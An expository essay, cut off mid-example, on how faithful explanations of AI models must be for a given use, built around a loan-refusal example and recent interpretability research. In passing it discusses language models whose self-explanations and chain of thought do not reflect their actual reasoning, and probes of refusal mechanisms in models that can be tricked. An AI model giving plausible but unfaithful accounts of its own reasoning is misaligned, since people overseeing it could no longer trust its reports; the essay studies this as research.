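# How faithful an explanation of an AI model must be for its intended use

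## What an explanation of an AI model is and when it is faithful

An explanation of an AI model is any output meant to tell a person why the model behaved as it did or how it works inside. A training procedure produces most modern models by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on examples. People want explanations because they can't understand the model just by reading those numbers. Doctors, loan officers, regulators and the engineers who built the model all have reasons to ask what it is doing, and researchers have built many tools that try to answer them.

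An explanation is faithful when it represents the model accurately. In some settings, the law requires this. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must describe factors the lender actually scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets this rule as a legal duty to be faithful. The definition leaves open how accurate an explanation must be and what it must be accurate about.

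### Five explanations of one loan decision

A lender can use a model that reads a loan application and returns the probability that the applicant will default, and refuse the loan if that probability is above some cutoff. The leading models on credit benchmarks are still large collections of small decision trees, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). But researchers have also tried language models, the kind behind chatbots, and these make a better example because all the common forms of explanation apply to them. In our example, a language model refuses an applicant who has a short credit history, heavy use of existing credit, a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries.

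A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute these scores. A researcher can delete or mask a part and measure how the output changes, measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the part, or fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input. Shapley methods average a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts.

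Shanklin and colleagues work through a small example in which the score is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. Short history and heavy use together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. A Shapley attribution starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Heavy use adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before short history and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its average is 2, as is short history's. The attribution is therefore 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 2 each for short history and heavy use, and a lender who reports the top two reasons names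 the delinquency and the inquiries.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. The classic example is also about a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Suppose that the score of the applicant with four blemishes is 3.5 above the cutoff. Clearing the delinquency would lower it by 3, which is not enough. Cutting credit use would lower it by 4, which is enough, and a longer history would also be enough. The counterfactual therefore identifies a factor that the two-reason notice omits. Neither explanation misdescribes the model, because one divides the whole gap between this applicant and an approved one among the factors, while the other identifies a small change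 that would bring the score past the cutoff.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read off some property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. For example, one could train a probe to tell whether an applicant's name is more common among Black or White Americans. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. They measured the average difference in activations between the two groups rather than training a classifier. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, almost the same rate, yet the internal difference grew through most of the network. When they added up to forty times that difference to the activations in the middle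 layers, nearly all of the 32 approvals they tested for White-associated names turned into refusals.

That is good evidence that the model holds information about race and that amplifying this information can change a decision. It is not evidence that race drove any ordinary decision, and the matching approval rates suggest that it mostly did not on these applications. On this evidence, "The model represents the applicant's race" would be a faithful reading but "The model refused her because of her race" would not, though a reader could easily infer the second from the first.

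A circuit is a set of internal components said to carry out a particular computation. In the loan model, it might be a few components that pick out debt and income, compare them, and pass the result to the place where the model forms its answer. Most real examples are simpler. One much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences that contain two names and repeat one of them. For example, the right continuation of "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers check such a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages or with values from other sentences, then testing whether the model still behaves as it did before.

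Finally, one can ask a language model why it refused the loan. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is similar. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small language models that predicted whether borrowers would repay. It asked each model whether each of 12 numerical features had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with attributions from SHAP, a popular Shapley tool. The models' answers agreed with SHAP on between 25% and 67% of the features, depending on the model and the wording, while guessing would get 33%.

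The test was small, and SHAP is itself an estimate, so errors in SHAP may account for some of the disagreement. The question was also loosely worded, since it asked about a feature's effect on "the classification task", which could reasonably be read as meaning loans in general. Still, AlMarri and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that the models based their answers on what the feature names suggest. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations do help predict what a model will do, though a few were highly misleading.

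### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation based on the names of a model's features will usually sound sensible, even if it doesn't describe how the model reasoned. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew a distinction that later work keeps returning to. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

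Jacovi and Goldberg argue, seemingly correctly, that user performance cannot measure how faithful an explanation is. They imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting words in the input. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right, and their decisions improve. The highlights still have nothing to do with how the model works. The example also poses a difficulty for judging explanations only by the good they do, because these explanations help users despite being unfaithful.

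Credit applicants cannot do much with attributions presented as a row of signed decimals, so several recent proposals have a language model turn them into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that a fluent rationale with no basis in the attributions is more persuasive than the correct one. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that, under tight instructions, language models reliably repeated a ranking of factors they were given. Without the ranking, they may choose factors that sound right for credit but do not reflect how the scoring model works.

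Explanations can also be faithful and implausible. Suppose an attribution shows that the loan model rewards missed payments. A loan officer would find that absurd, but if it is true, it is important for her to know. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat such cases as evidence of a fault in the model. They also argue that a useful explanation must meet a minimum level of both faithfulness and intelligibility, meaning how well its user can understand it. An explanation can easily pass a careless test of faithfulness. As Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, an explanation that repeats the whole input never leaves out a factor that mattered. Such an explanation doesn't show the user which factors those were.

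An explanation's faithfulness is separate from the model's accuracy. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Faithfulness is descriptive accuracy. If the loan model turns down reliable borrowers because of their postcode, an explanation that reports the postcode is faithful even though the model is bad. An explanation that gave low income as the reason would be unfaithful, however sensible it looked.

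So nobody should grade an explanation by whether it leads to the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg make this a rule, arguing that people need explanations of a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how much a test can miss when it ignores the rule. They took several circuits for the two-names task, one made by hand and the others found automatically, and scored them separately on the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and the ones it gets wrong. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The gap remained when they compared sentences on which the model had been about equally decided, so close calls do not account for it. The handmade circuit scored 0.956 on the usual average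 measure, where 1 means the full model's performance, but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. A circuit like this is a decent account of how a model succeeds, but it doesn't give the account of failure needed by someone who wants to know why the loan model turned down a good borrower.

### Faithful enough

Jacovi and Goldberg would probably object to discarding that circuit as unfaithful. They thought the field was too quick to reject a method of explanation once someone found a case where it misdescribed the model. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and expected such cases to keep turning up, because an explanation is an approximation. It loses information by design, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs.

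Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness instead, so that researchers could say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". They suggested grading it by model and task, since a method might be faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews and unfaithful for answering questions. They also suggested grading it by region of the input, down to a single case. Attributions for the loan model might be faithful for salaried applicants with long records and unfaithful for the self-employed, and a lender who knew this could keep using them for the first group. Jacovi and Goldberg did not supply a measure but challenged the field to develop one, and they left open how much faithfulness each purpose requires.

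The word "faithful" is widely used in 2026, but its meaning is still loose. Most researchers start from something like the 2020 definition but differ over what an explanation has to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that produce the same outputs as the model from those that also follow its internal steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts this distinction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, find a weaker kind of match in a new tool that turns a model's activations into English. The tool's training checks the English by turning it back into activations. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can pass this check by identifying the activation without describing what it does, just as a case number identifies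 a loan file but doesn't include the lender's reason for refusing the loan.

Researchers also differ over how close the match must be and how to measure it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated set of interventions on the model and a stated tolerance for error. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows why such precision is needed. It applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases of chain of thought, and they rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the cases faithful.

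Shanklin and colleagues offer the most helpful account of why this keeps happening, at least for explanations that score or select parts of an input. In their view, the competing tests share an incomplete idea of faithfulness. An explanation has to be accurate, but its accuracy can be judged only if it makes a definite claim, and often it doesn't make one. A list of two reasons for refusing a loan could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough on their own for a refusal. Someone has to choose between these meanings, and also choose which other applications to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues call a full set of such choices a faithfulness specification. They argue that the setting in which people use the explanation is what can justify one specification over another.

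Under the fit-for-purpose view, which builds on both proposals, the kind and degree of faithfulness an explanation needs depend on its use case, meaning a named task, with a user and a decision, that the explanation is meant to help with. The same explanation of the same model may therefore be faithful enough for one use but not for another. The uses that matter most here are debugging a model, giving recourse (steps toward a better decision) to the people it turns down, learning science from it, monitoring and steering its behaviour, and auditing it for faults.

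## The kinds and degrees of faithfulness

To judge whether an explanation is faithful enough, a lender needs to know whether it covers one applicant, people with similar records, or everyone who might apply. The lender also needs to know what the explanation is meant to show about the factors it lists, and whether it describes only how the output changes with the input or also the causes inside the model. Finally, the lender needs to decide how large an error is acceptable and whether the error must stay small for every applicant or only on average. An explanation can do well on some of these points and badly on others, so faithfulness can't be measured on a single scale.

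### The faithfulness specification

Shanklin and colleagues deal most carefully with the first two questions, for attributions and for rationales. A rationale is a set of input features picked out as important, with no scores attached. Their faithfulness specification has three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which a tester runs the model, along with how often each alteration comes up. The assessment rule fixes which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule turns the results into one number, usually by taking the mean. For an explanation e of the model's output on an input x, this gives

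Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

where ν stands for the choice of comparisons, ℓ for the assessment rule and A for the aggregation rule.

Three common metrics fit this form. Each uses s(x), the score the model gives to the output that needs explaining, such as the log-odds of default for a refused applicant. The first metric, infidelity, applies to attributions. The tester changes the input by some amount I, uses the attribution φ to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

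infidelity = mean over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better. The other two metrics apply to a rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model's output score stays high when only the chosen features are kept. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, because it means the output score falls when those features are removed.

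For the refused applicant with four blemishes, the Shapley attribution was 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 2 each for short history and heavy use, which did harm only in combination. If a tester clears one blemish at a time, the attribution is exactly right about the delinquency and the inquiries. For short history and for heavy use, it predicts a fall of 2 when the real fall is 4, so its infidelity is (0 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2. A rival attribution that gave 4 to each of those two factors would have an infidelity of 0. But if the tester clears both factors together, the Shapley attribution correctly predicts a fall of 4 and the rival predicts 8. Which attribution is more faithful therefore depends on which changes to the application the tester decides matter.

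Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form and sort them into three families by what a good explanation has to get right.

| Family | Metric | What the tester does | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Makes random changes to the input | The attribution predicts each change in the score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Resets random groups of features to baseline values | Summed attributions rise and fall with the drop in the score |
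| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Removes the chosen features | The score falls a lot |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Scrambles the top-ranked features step by step | The score falls quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Adds noise to the top-ranked features | The prediction moves a lot, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keeps only the chosen features | The score stays high |
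| Retained support and invariance | Insertion score | Restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | The score recovers quickly |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Adds noise to everything outside the top-ranked features | The prediction barely moves |

Different families of metrics can favor different explanations of the same model output. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes-or-no features, whose score is 20 when all four are present, and three attributions of that score. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the others. But its two top-ranked features alone produce a score of only 1, the worst sufficiency of the three. The second attribution has the best sufficiency. The third has the best comprehensiveness, since removing its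 top two features lowers the score from 20 to 1.

The eight metrics in Shanklin and colleagues' scheme leave out tests that alter the model itself, such as removing the supposedly important features and retraining. The scheme also doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, though Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may work there.

### When either factor is enough

A smaller example shows why the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness matters. Suppose a model's score for refusal is 0.9 if factor A or factor B is present, and 0.1 if neither is. An applicant with both factors is refused. One explanation of her refusal is "A", and another is "A and B".

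Keeping only A leaves the score at 0.9, so the sufficiency of "A" is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the best value this model allows. Removing A also leaves the score at 0.9, because B is still there, so the comprehensiveness of "A" is 0 too, the worst value this model allows. For "A and B", sufficiency is again 0, but removing both factors lowers the score to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8.

Suppose that A is a missed payment and B is a postcode. If the applicant hears only about A, she may spend months clearing the missed payment and then be refused again. An investigator who suspects discrimination by postcode needs to hear about B, which the explanation "A" omits despite its perfect sufficiency score. Both need an explanation with high comprehensiveness. A reviewer inside the bank may only need to confirm that the refusal had at least one legitimate ground that was enough by itself. For her, "A" is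 the right explanation, and "A and B" could mislead because it is easy to read as a claim that the model needed both.

Neither explanation quite captures how the model works, which is that either factor alone would have been enough. A list of factors cannot express "either", so no metric for lists can reward it. Attributions have a related problem. Removing just one factor does not change the output, so if a test removes one factor at a time, an attribution of 0 to both A and B gets a perfect infidelity score of 0. That attribution is accurate about single removals but would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that neither factor mattered. The Shapley attribution gives each factor 0.4, which splits the credit sensibly but wrongly predicts that removing A alone would have an effect.

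### Correlation, cause and the single case

These metrics treat the model as a box with inputs and outputs. Explanations of a model's internals also differ in the kind of causal claim they make. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung is association, or whether A goes together with B. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, or whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next rung up. *What's your Use Case?*, an earlier workshop paper, used the same ladder to break mechanistic interpretability into separate claims that need separate tests.

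Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher can train a probe on one layer's activations and find that it predicts refusals. This shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If she replaces the activations and the refusal rate changes, she has shown that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She has not shown that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. Finally, she can take one prompt that did trick the model and ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run and doesn't carry over to other prompts without further assumptions.

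The mortgage experiment by Tripathy and Buckmann reached the middle rung of this ladder. "The model refused her because of her race" belongs on the top rung because it is a counterfactual claim about one person.

An explanation supported by association can fail when tested by intervention. Joshi and colleagues recount a standard example from BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe on BERT's activations identifies parts of speech with over 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that such probes use, the model predicted words almost as well as before. It seems to have made little use of that information. Joshi and colleagues call an explanation instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as predicting a label, and ontologically faithful if it describes what actually happens inside the model. They think much interpretability research demonstrates instrumental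 adequacy but implies ontological faithfulness.

Counterfactual questions, the top rung, seem easy to answer for a neural network when they concern particular activations at a particular layer. Someone can rerun the same prompt with different activations and see what happens, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It is less clear that this works for the questions people usually care about. The condition "if the model had not thought the request was harmless" does not pick out one set of activations, so someone has to decide what else stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open question when replacing activations in a language model gives the true counterfactual answer.

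The problem of A or B also arises inside the network. Researchers often find a set of components whose activations are enough to change a behaviour and then describe it as the mechanism for that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point out that another set may have the same effect, so the evidence shows that the components are sufficient but not that they are necessary or unique. They recommend both restoring the components to see whether the behaviour returns and corrupting them to see whether it disappears.

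Explanations in words need the same care, so Šekrst and Geld object to testing them by reconstruction alone. In their example, an explanation describes an internal state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. In the extreme case, deleting the second claim makes no difference to the reconstruction. Testing that claim requires altering the state and checking whether the model responds as the explanation predicts.

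When a model explains a decision, one computation produces the decision and another produces the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) observes that the usual tests work with text and behaviour. Testers edit the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes, or check whether the explanation mentions it. A model could pass all of these tests by guessing well, even if the real cause had no influence on the computation that writes the explanation. A good guess may be fine for predicting the model's next answer, but it is poor evidence that the model can report on its own workings.

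### Explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart

Even a claim on the right rung may not be the only one that fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. In their example, looking at or weighing two iron filings won't reveal that only one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature can be named. It is trained to reconstruct the activations from few features. Many different sets of features can do this about equally well, so a good training score does not show that a researcher has found the features the model uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points end up with different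 features, and that random baselines match trained autoencoders on some tests.

How much does this ambiguity matter? Joshi and colleagues answer that it depends on the task, and they offer a short table of the least that three tasks require:

| Task | What the method must recover |
|---|---|
| Binary classification | The concepts up to an affine transformation, meaning any reversible mixing and shifting that keeps straight-line boundaries straight |
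| Steering | The right block of dimensions for a concept, though the dimensions inside the block may be mixed |
| Knowledge editing | Each element separately |

For example, suppose a layer of the loan model represents two quantities, the applicant's income and the politeness of her covering letter. A researcher's method finds two features, income plus politeness and income minus politeness. If the researcher only wants to classify applicants by income, the mixing does no harm. Adding the two features cancels out politeness and gives twice the income, and a simple classifier will learn to do that.

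Steering has different requirements. It changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. If the researcher increases the first feature to see how the model treats richer applicants, she also makes them politer, so she needs the financial dimensions separated from the stylistic ones. It doesn't matter much if income and savings are mixed when she only wants to increase "financial health" in general. Knowledge editing, which means changing one thing the model has stored while leaving the rest alone, has stricter requirements. Someone who wants to correct the model's record of one lending rule can't use a feature that mixes it with three others.

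Here the levels form a scale, since a method that recovers each element separately is good enough for all three tasks, and a method that recovers only a mixture is good enough for the first. The table is probably the most exact statement so far of the idea that different uses need different degrees of faithfulness, but it is a proposal, not a finding. Joshi and colleagues argue for it from the mathematics of each task, say only that steering "may benefit" from the middle level, and list as an open question which levels are enough in practice. They also use equivalence classes to argue against the view that success on well-chosen tasks is all that interpretability needs.

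### Claims that go beyond the evidence

If people choose explanations by what they can support, it matters whether researchers describe them accurately. Joshi and colleagues examined this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, published between 2021 and 2026. They gave each claim two positions on the ladder, one for the method behind it and one for its wording. For wording, they put "predicts" and "correlates with" on the bottom rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the top one, on the grounds that these last three suggest a unique or necessary mechanism.

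Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method supported. The wording was one rung too high in 76 claims and two rungs too high in 23. In a typical one-rung case, a paper replaces activations and then claims to have found "the circuit". In a typical two-rung case, a paper trains a probe and then says that the model "encodes" something. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so the need to compress results into an abstract does not seem to explain the problem. The rate was highest in papers that search for circuits, at 64% on average, and lowest in applied work, at 35%.

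These figures need some caution. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial annotation. Seven language models repeated the classification and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the team checked 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. The annotators also ignored hedges, counting "may encode" the same as "encodes". Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can extract the information, and "the circuit" to mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%.

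They ask readers not to take the study as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable, which seems fair, since one of the papers whose wording they found too strong has held up in several independent replications. The study measures how often a reader who takes the words at face value could come away believing too much. This is still a problem when matching explanations to uses, because the person who acts on an explanation is often not the person who produced it. An official who reads that researchers have found "the deception circuit" may reasonably think that switching it off would stop the deception.

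### Tolerance, averages and worst cases

The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, takes up the remaining questions. Once someone has fixed a family of interventions and a tolerance, an attribution has to meet two conditions. The first is agreement. For every intervention in the family, the change in the output that the attribution predicts must be within the tolerance of the change that actually occurs:

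| actual change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

The second condition is validity, which means that the model's training must have prepared it for these interventions. For example, a tester might measure sufficiency by deleting most of the words in a loan application. If the model wasn't trained on such fragments, its score may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Guide Labs avoids this problem by training its own model on text with many words masked out.

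Guide Labs uses the two conditions to diagnose older methods. Probes fail on agreement because knowing that information is present does not predict what happens when someone changes it. Sparse autoencoders and chain of thought also fail on agreement, because standard training does not tie them to the computation behind the answer. Methods that delete or replace parts of the input tend to fail on validity. These diagnoses mean that standard training guarantees neither condition, though an individual probe may still pick out something the model uses.

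The validity condition is sensible for someone who wants to know why the model refused an ordinary applicant, but it seems too strict as a general requirement. Attackers also use inputs that the model's training did not prepare it for, and a security team needs explanations that hold for those inputs, which the condition excludes.

Guide Labs also separates causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness, which concerns how well the human label on an internal variable describes it. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. An attribution to that variable may be causally faithful, because it perfectly predicts what happens when someone turns the variable down, even though the label omits the gender information a fairness auditor would want. In its definition, Guide Labs also requires coverage, the share of a prediction that the labelled variables account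 for, and asks developers to report the rest.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the interventions and the tolerance used to test it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a statistical test for circuits and other simplified versions of a network. The test makes matching changes in the network and in its simplified version, compares the outputs and averages the results. One setting controls how drastic the changes are. At 0.1 the test certifies agreement under mild changes, and at 0.5 under much more severe ones. A report might describe both results as "certified faithful", although they are different claims.

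The chosen tolerance can even reverse which of two models appears to have the simpler mechanism. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard language model with one made more robust by adversarial training, which exposes a model to disturbances meant to cause mistakes. It measured how many connections a circuit needs to reproduce each model's behaviour when completing sentences that contain two names. The standard model needs the smaller circuit if the circuit has to recover only 70% of the behaviour, and the two models tie at 80% to 85%. At 90% the robust model needs 1,000 connections and the standard one 4,000, and at 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000 respectively.

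The last choice is between averages and guarantees. Most of the eight metrics report a mean, which can hide large errors on individual inputs, as it did with the handmade circuit for the two-names task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a circuit is robust only if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's at every point in a continuous region of inputs, such as all the images that differ from a given one by less than a small amount.

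The researchers searched for circuits in small image-recognition models by starting with the whole network and removing components one at a time, keeping each removal if the remaining circuit still matched the model. One version of the search checked the match on sampled inputs, the usual method. The other used a verifier, a program that mathematically proves the match holds throughout the region. They then tested both kinds of circuit against the strict standard. The circuits from sampling met it in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in 9.5% to 27.6% of cases on three other datasets. The verified circuits met it every time and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10.

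So at this scale, a much stronger guarantee makes the circuits only slightly less simple. It does take far more computing time, about 50 minutes for each CIFAR-10 circuit with the verified search, compared with a quarter of a second with the sampled one. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. The proof also covers only the worst case near particular images, so it doesn't rule out failure on a very different kind of picture.

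Whether anyone needs such a guarantee depends on what happens when the explanation is wrong. An engineer who wants ideas about where a bug might be can use a circuit that usually matches the model, because she will test the ideas anyway. Average faithfulness is of little use to someone who wants to certify that a model never does a certain thing, because she is looking for the rare exceptions.

### Is faithfulness a confused idea?

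Many faithfulness metrics disagree with one another, and some researchers have come close to saying that there is no such thing as faithfulness to measure. Shanklin and colleagues quote one team that found certain metrics too unreliable for real use, and another that doubted whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for models that work on networks of linked data.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that metrics can disagree for different reasons. People may have rival ideas of what they are measuring, as they do with fairness. They may agree on exactly what to measure but have imperfect instruments, like two thermometers that give different readings in the same room. Or they may share a general idea that leaves some details unspecified, and fill in those details differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree mostly for this last reason.

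Their first argument comes from rewriting the eight metrics. All eight score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original did, so the metrics differ in what they define, not in how well they measure it. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the metrics, is that accuracy is always about some claim, and a list of factors alone is not yet a claim. A metro map is right about the order of the stations and wrong about the distances between them, but that doesn't make the accuracy of maps a confused idea.

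The second argument seems stronger to me. The first follows partly from the method, because Shanklin and colleagues admit only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so it is not surprising that those metrics share a behavioural standard. They acknowledge that a rival idea of faithfulness might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

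That rival idea has supporters in work on explaining a model's internals. In most cases, the choice between matching a model's outputs and matching its steps looks like one more detail to specify. If both sides say which they mean, they can agree that the circuit matches the outputs but not the steps, and then discuss which a given user needs. But someone who holds that faithfulness means matching the steps, whatever the use, disagrees about the concept itself, and a fuller specification won't settle that.

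The reply also does not justify every metric. Some disagreements come from poor measurement, for example when deleting words produces text that confuses the model. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, can be part of either the definition or the measurement, depending on the setting.

A more practical worry is that faithfulness is easy to abuse when so much of its definition is left open. In the four-feature example, anyone who wanted to promote one of the three attributions could find a respectable metric that ranked it first. Reporting the specification, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, helps only if the developer must also justify it by something other than the result. They look for that justification in the explanation's setting, which includes its form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. For the notices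 that American lenders send to refused applicants, they found that the setting supported some of the choices and left others open.

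## The argument that the purpose sets the standard

The fit-for-purpose view rests on a short argument:

1. An explanation of a model is a means to some end.
2. Ends differ in which errors are costly.
3. No explanation that a person can use is accurate in every respect.
4. So the end has to set the standard of accuracy.

Theorems support the claim that no usable explanation is accurate in every respect, though they prove less than people sometimes think. The step from that claim to the conclusion that the purpose sets the standard also needs some further support.

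### Explanations as tools

The argument comes from the philosophy of science, where it concerns simulations of hurricanes and rivers. Their builders leave out some processes and knowingly simplify others. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence confirms such a model, since everyone knows from the start that it is false. She asks instead whether someone can use it for a particular purpose.

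Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. In her example of a type of use, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center would use a simulation of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. Whether the simulation is adequate depends on the forecasters, their procedure and their working conditions as well as on the physics.

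An explanation of an AI model is also a simplified model of something, so Parker's account applies with few changes. The Shapley attribution for the applicant with four blemishes ranked the delinquency first. An engineer who knows that Shapley methods average over feature orders can use it to see roughly where the score came from. The applicant might read the same list as advice and clear the delinquency, but the lender would refuse her again.

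Philosophers have applied similar reasoning to AI. On one account, people explain a model to change what somebody believes or understands, so the right method depends on which aspect of the model needs explaining, to whom, and why. This would explain why methods vary so much, since their inventors had different aims. Joshi and colleagues name Nyrup and Robinson (2022), who defend a position called explanatory pragmatism, among the forerunners of the view that interpretability is relative to a purpose.

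*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that no single solution fits every case, but calls the picture of methods serving particular people in particular contexts "crucially incomplete" because that picture neglects coordinated research into how trained systems are organised inside. A defender can fairly reply that finding this out is itself a purpose, but this stretches the word until almost anything counts as one. The claim that explanations are means to ends then implies only that nobody should grade an explanation without saying what it is supposed to achieve.

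The claim about serious errors is the easiest to accept. An engineer looking for a bug can work with ten suggestions even if nine are wrong, because each takes an hour to test. An applicant who acts on one wrong suggestion may lose a year. For an auditor, a false alarm takes some time to check, but an omission could defeat the purpose of the audit. Parker adds that the reliability a tool needs can vary with the importance of the purpose.

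Scientists already judge models by their purpose. The conference talk *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some of the latest climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### Why one explanation cannot serve every end

A model's weights describe it with perfect accuracy, but nobody can use them as an explanation. The claim that explanations must err can therefore apply only to explanations simpler than the model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, made this claim precise for eight popular attribution methods.

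They showed that all eight follow one recipe. The method takes the input x₀ that needs explaining and a neighbourhood Z of altered versions of it. It then looks within a class G of simple models, usually linear ones, for the model g that stays closest to the big model f across that neighbourhood:

g* = the g in G with the smallest average error ℓ(f, g) over inputs drawn from Z

The weights of g* are the explanation. The methods differ in how they measure the error and, above all, in the neighbourhood they use. SmoothGrad and plain gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to tiny changes, add small random noise to the input. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion switch features on and off.

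Two invented loan models use only income, and a higher score means a greater risk of default. The scores follow straight lines between the listed incomes.

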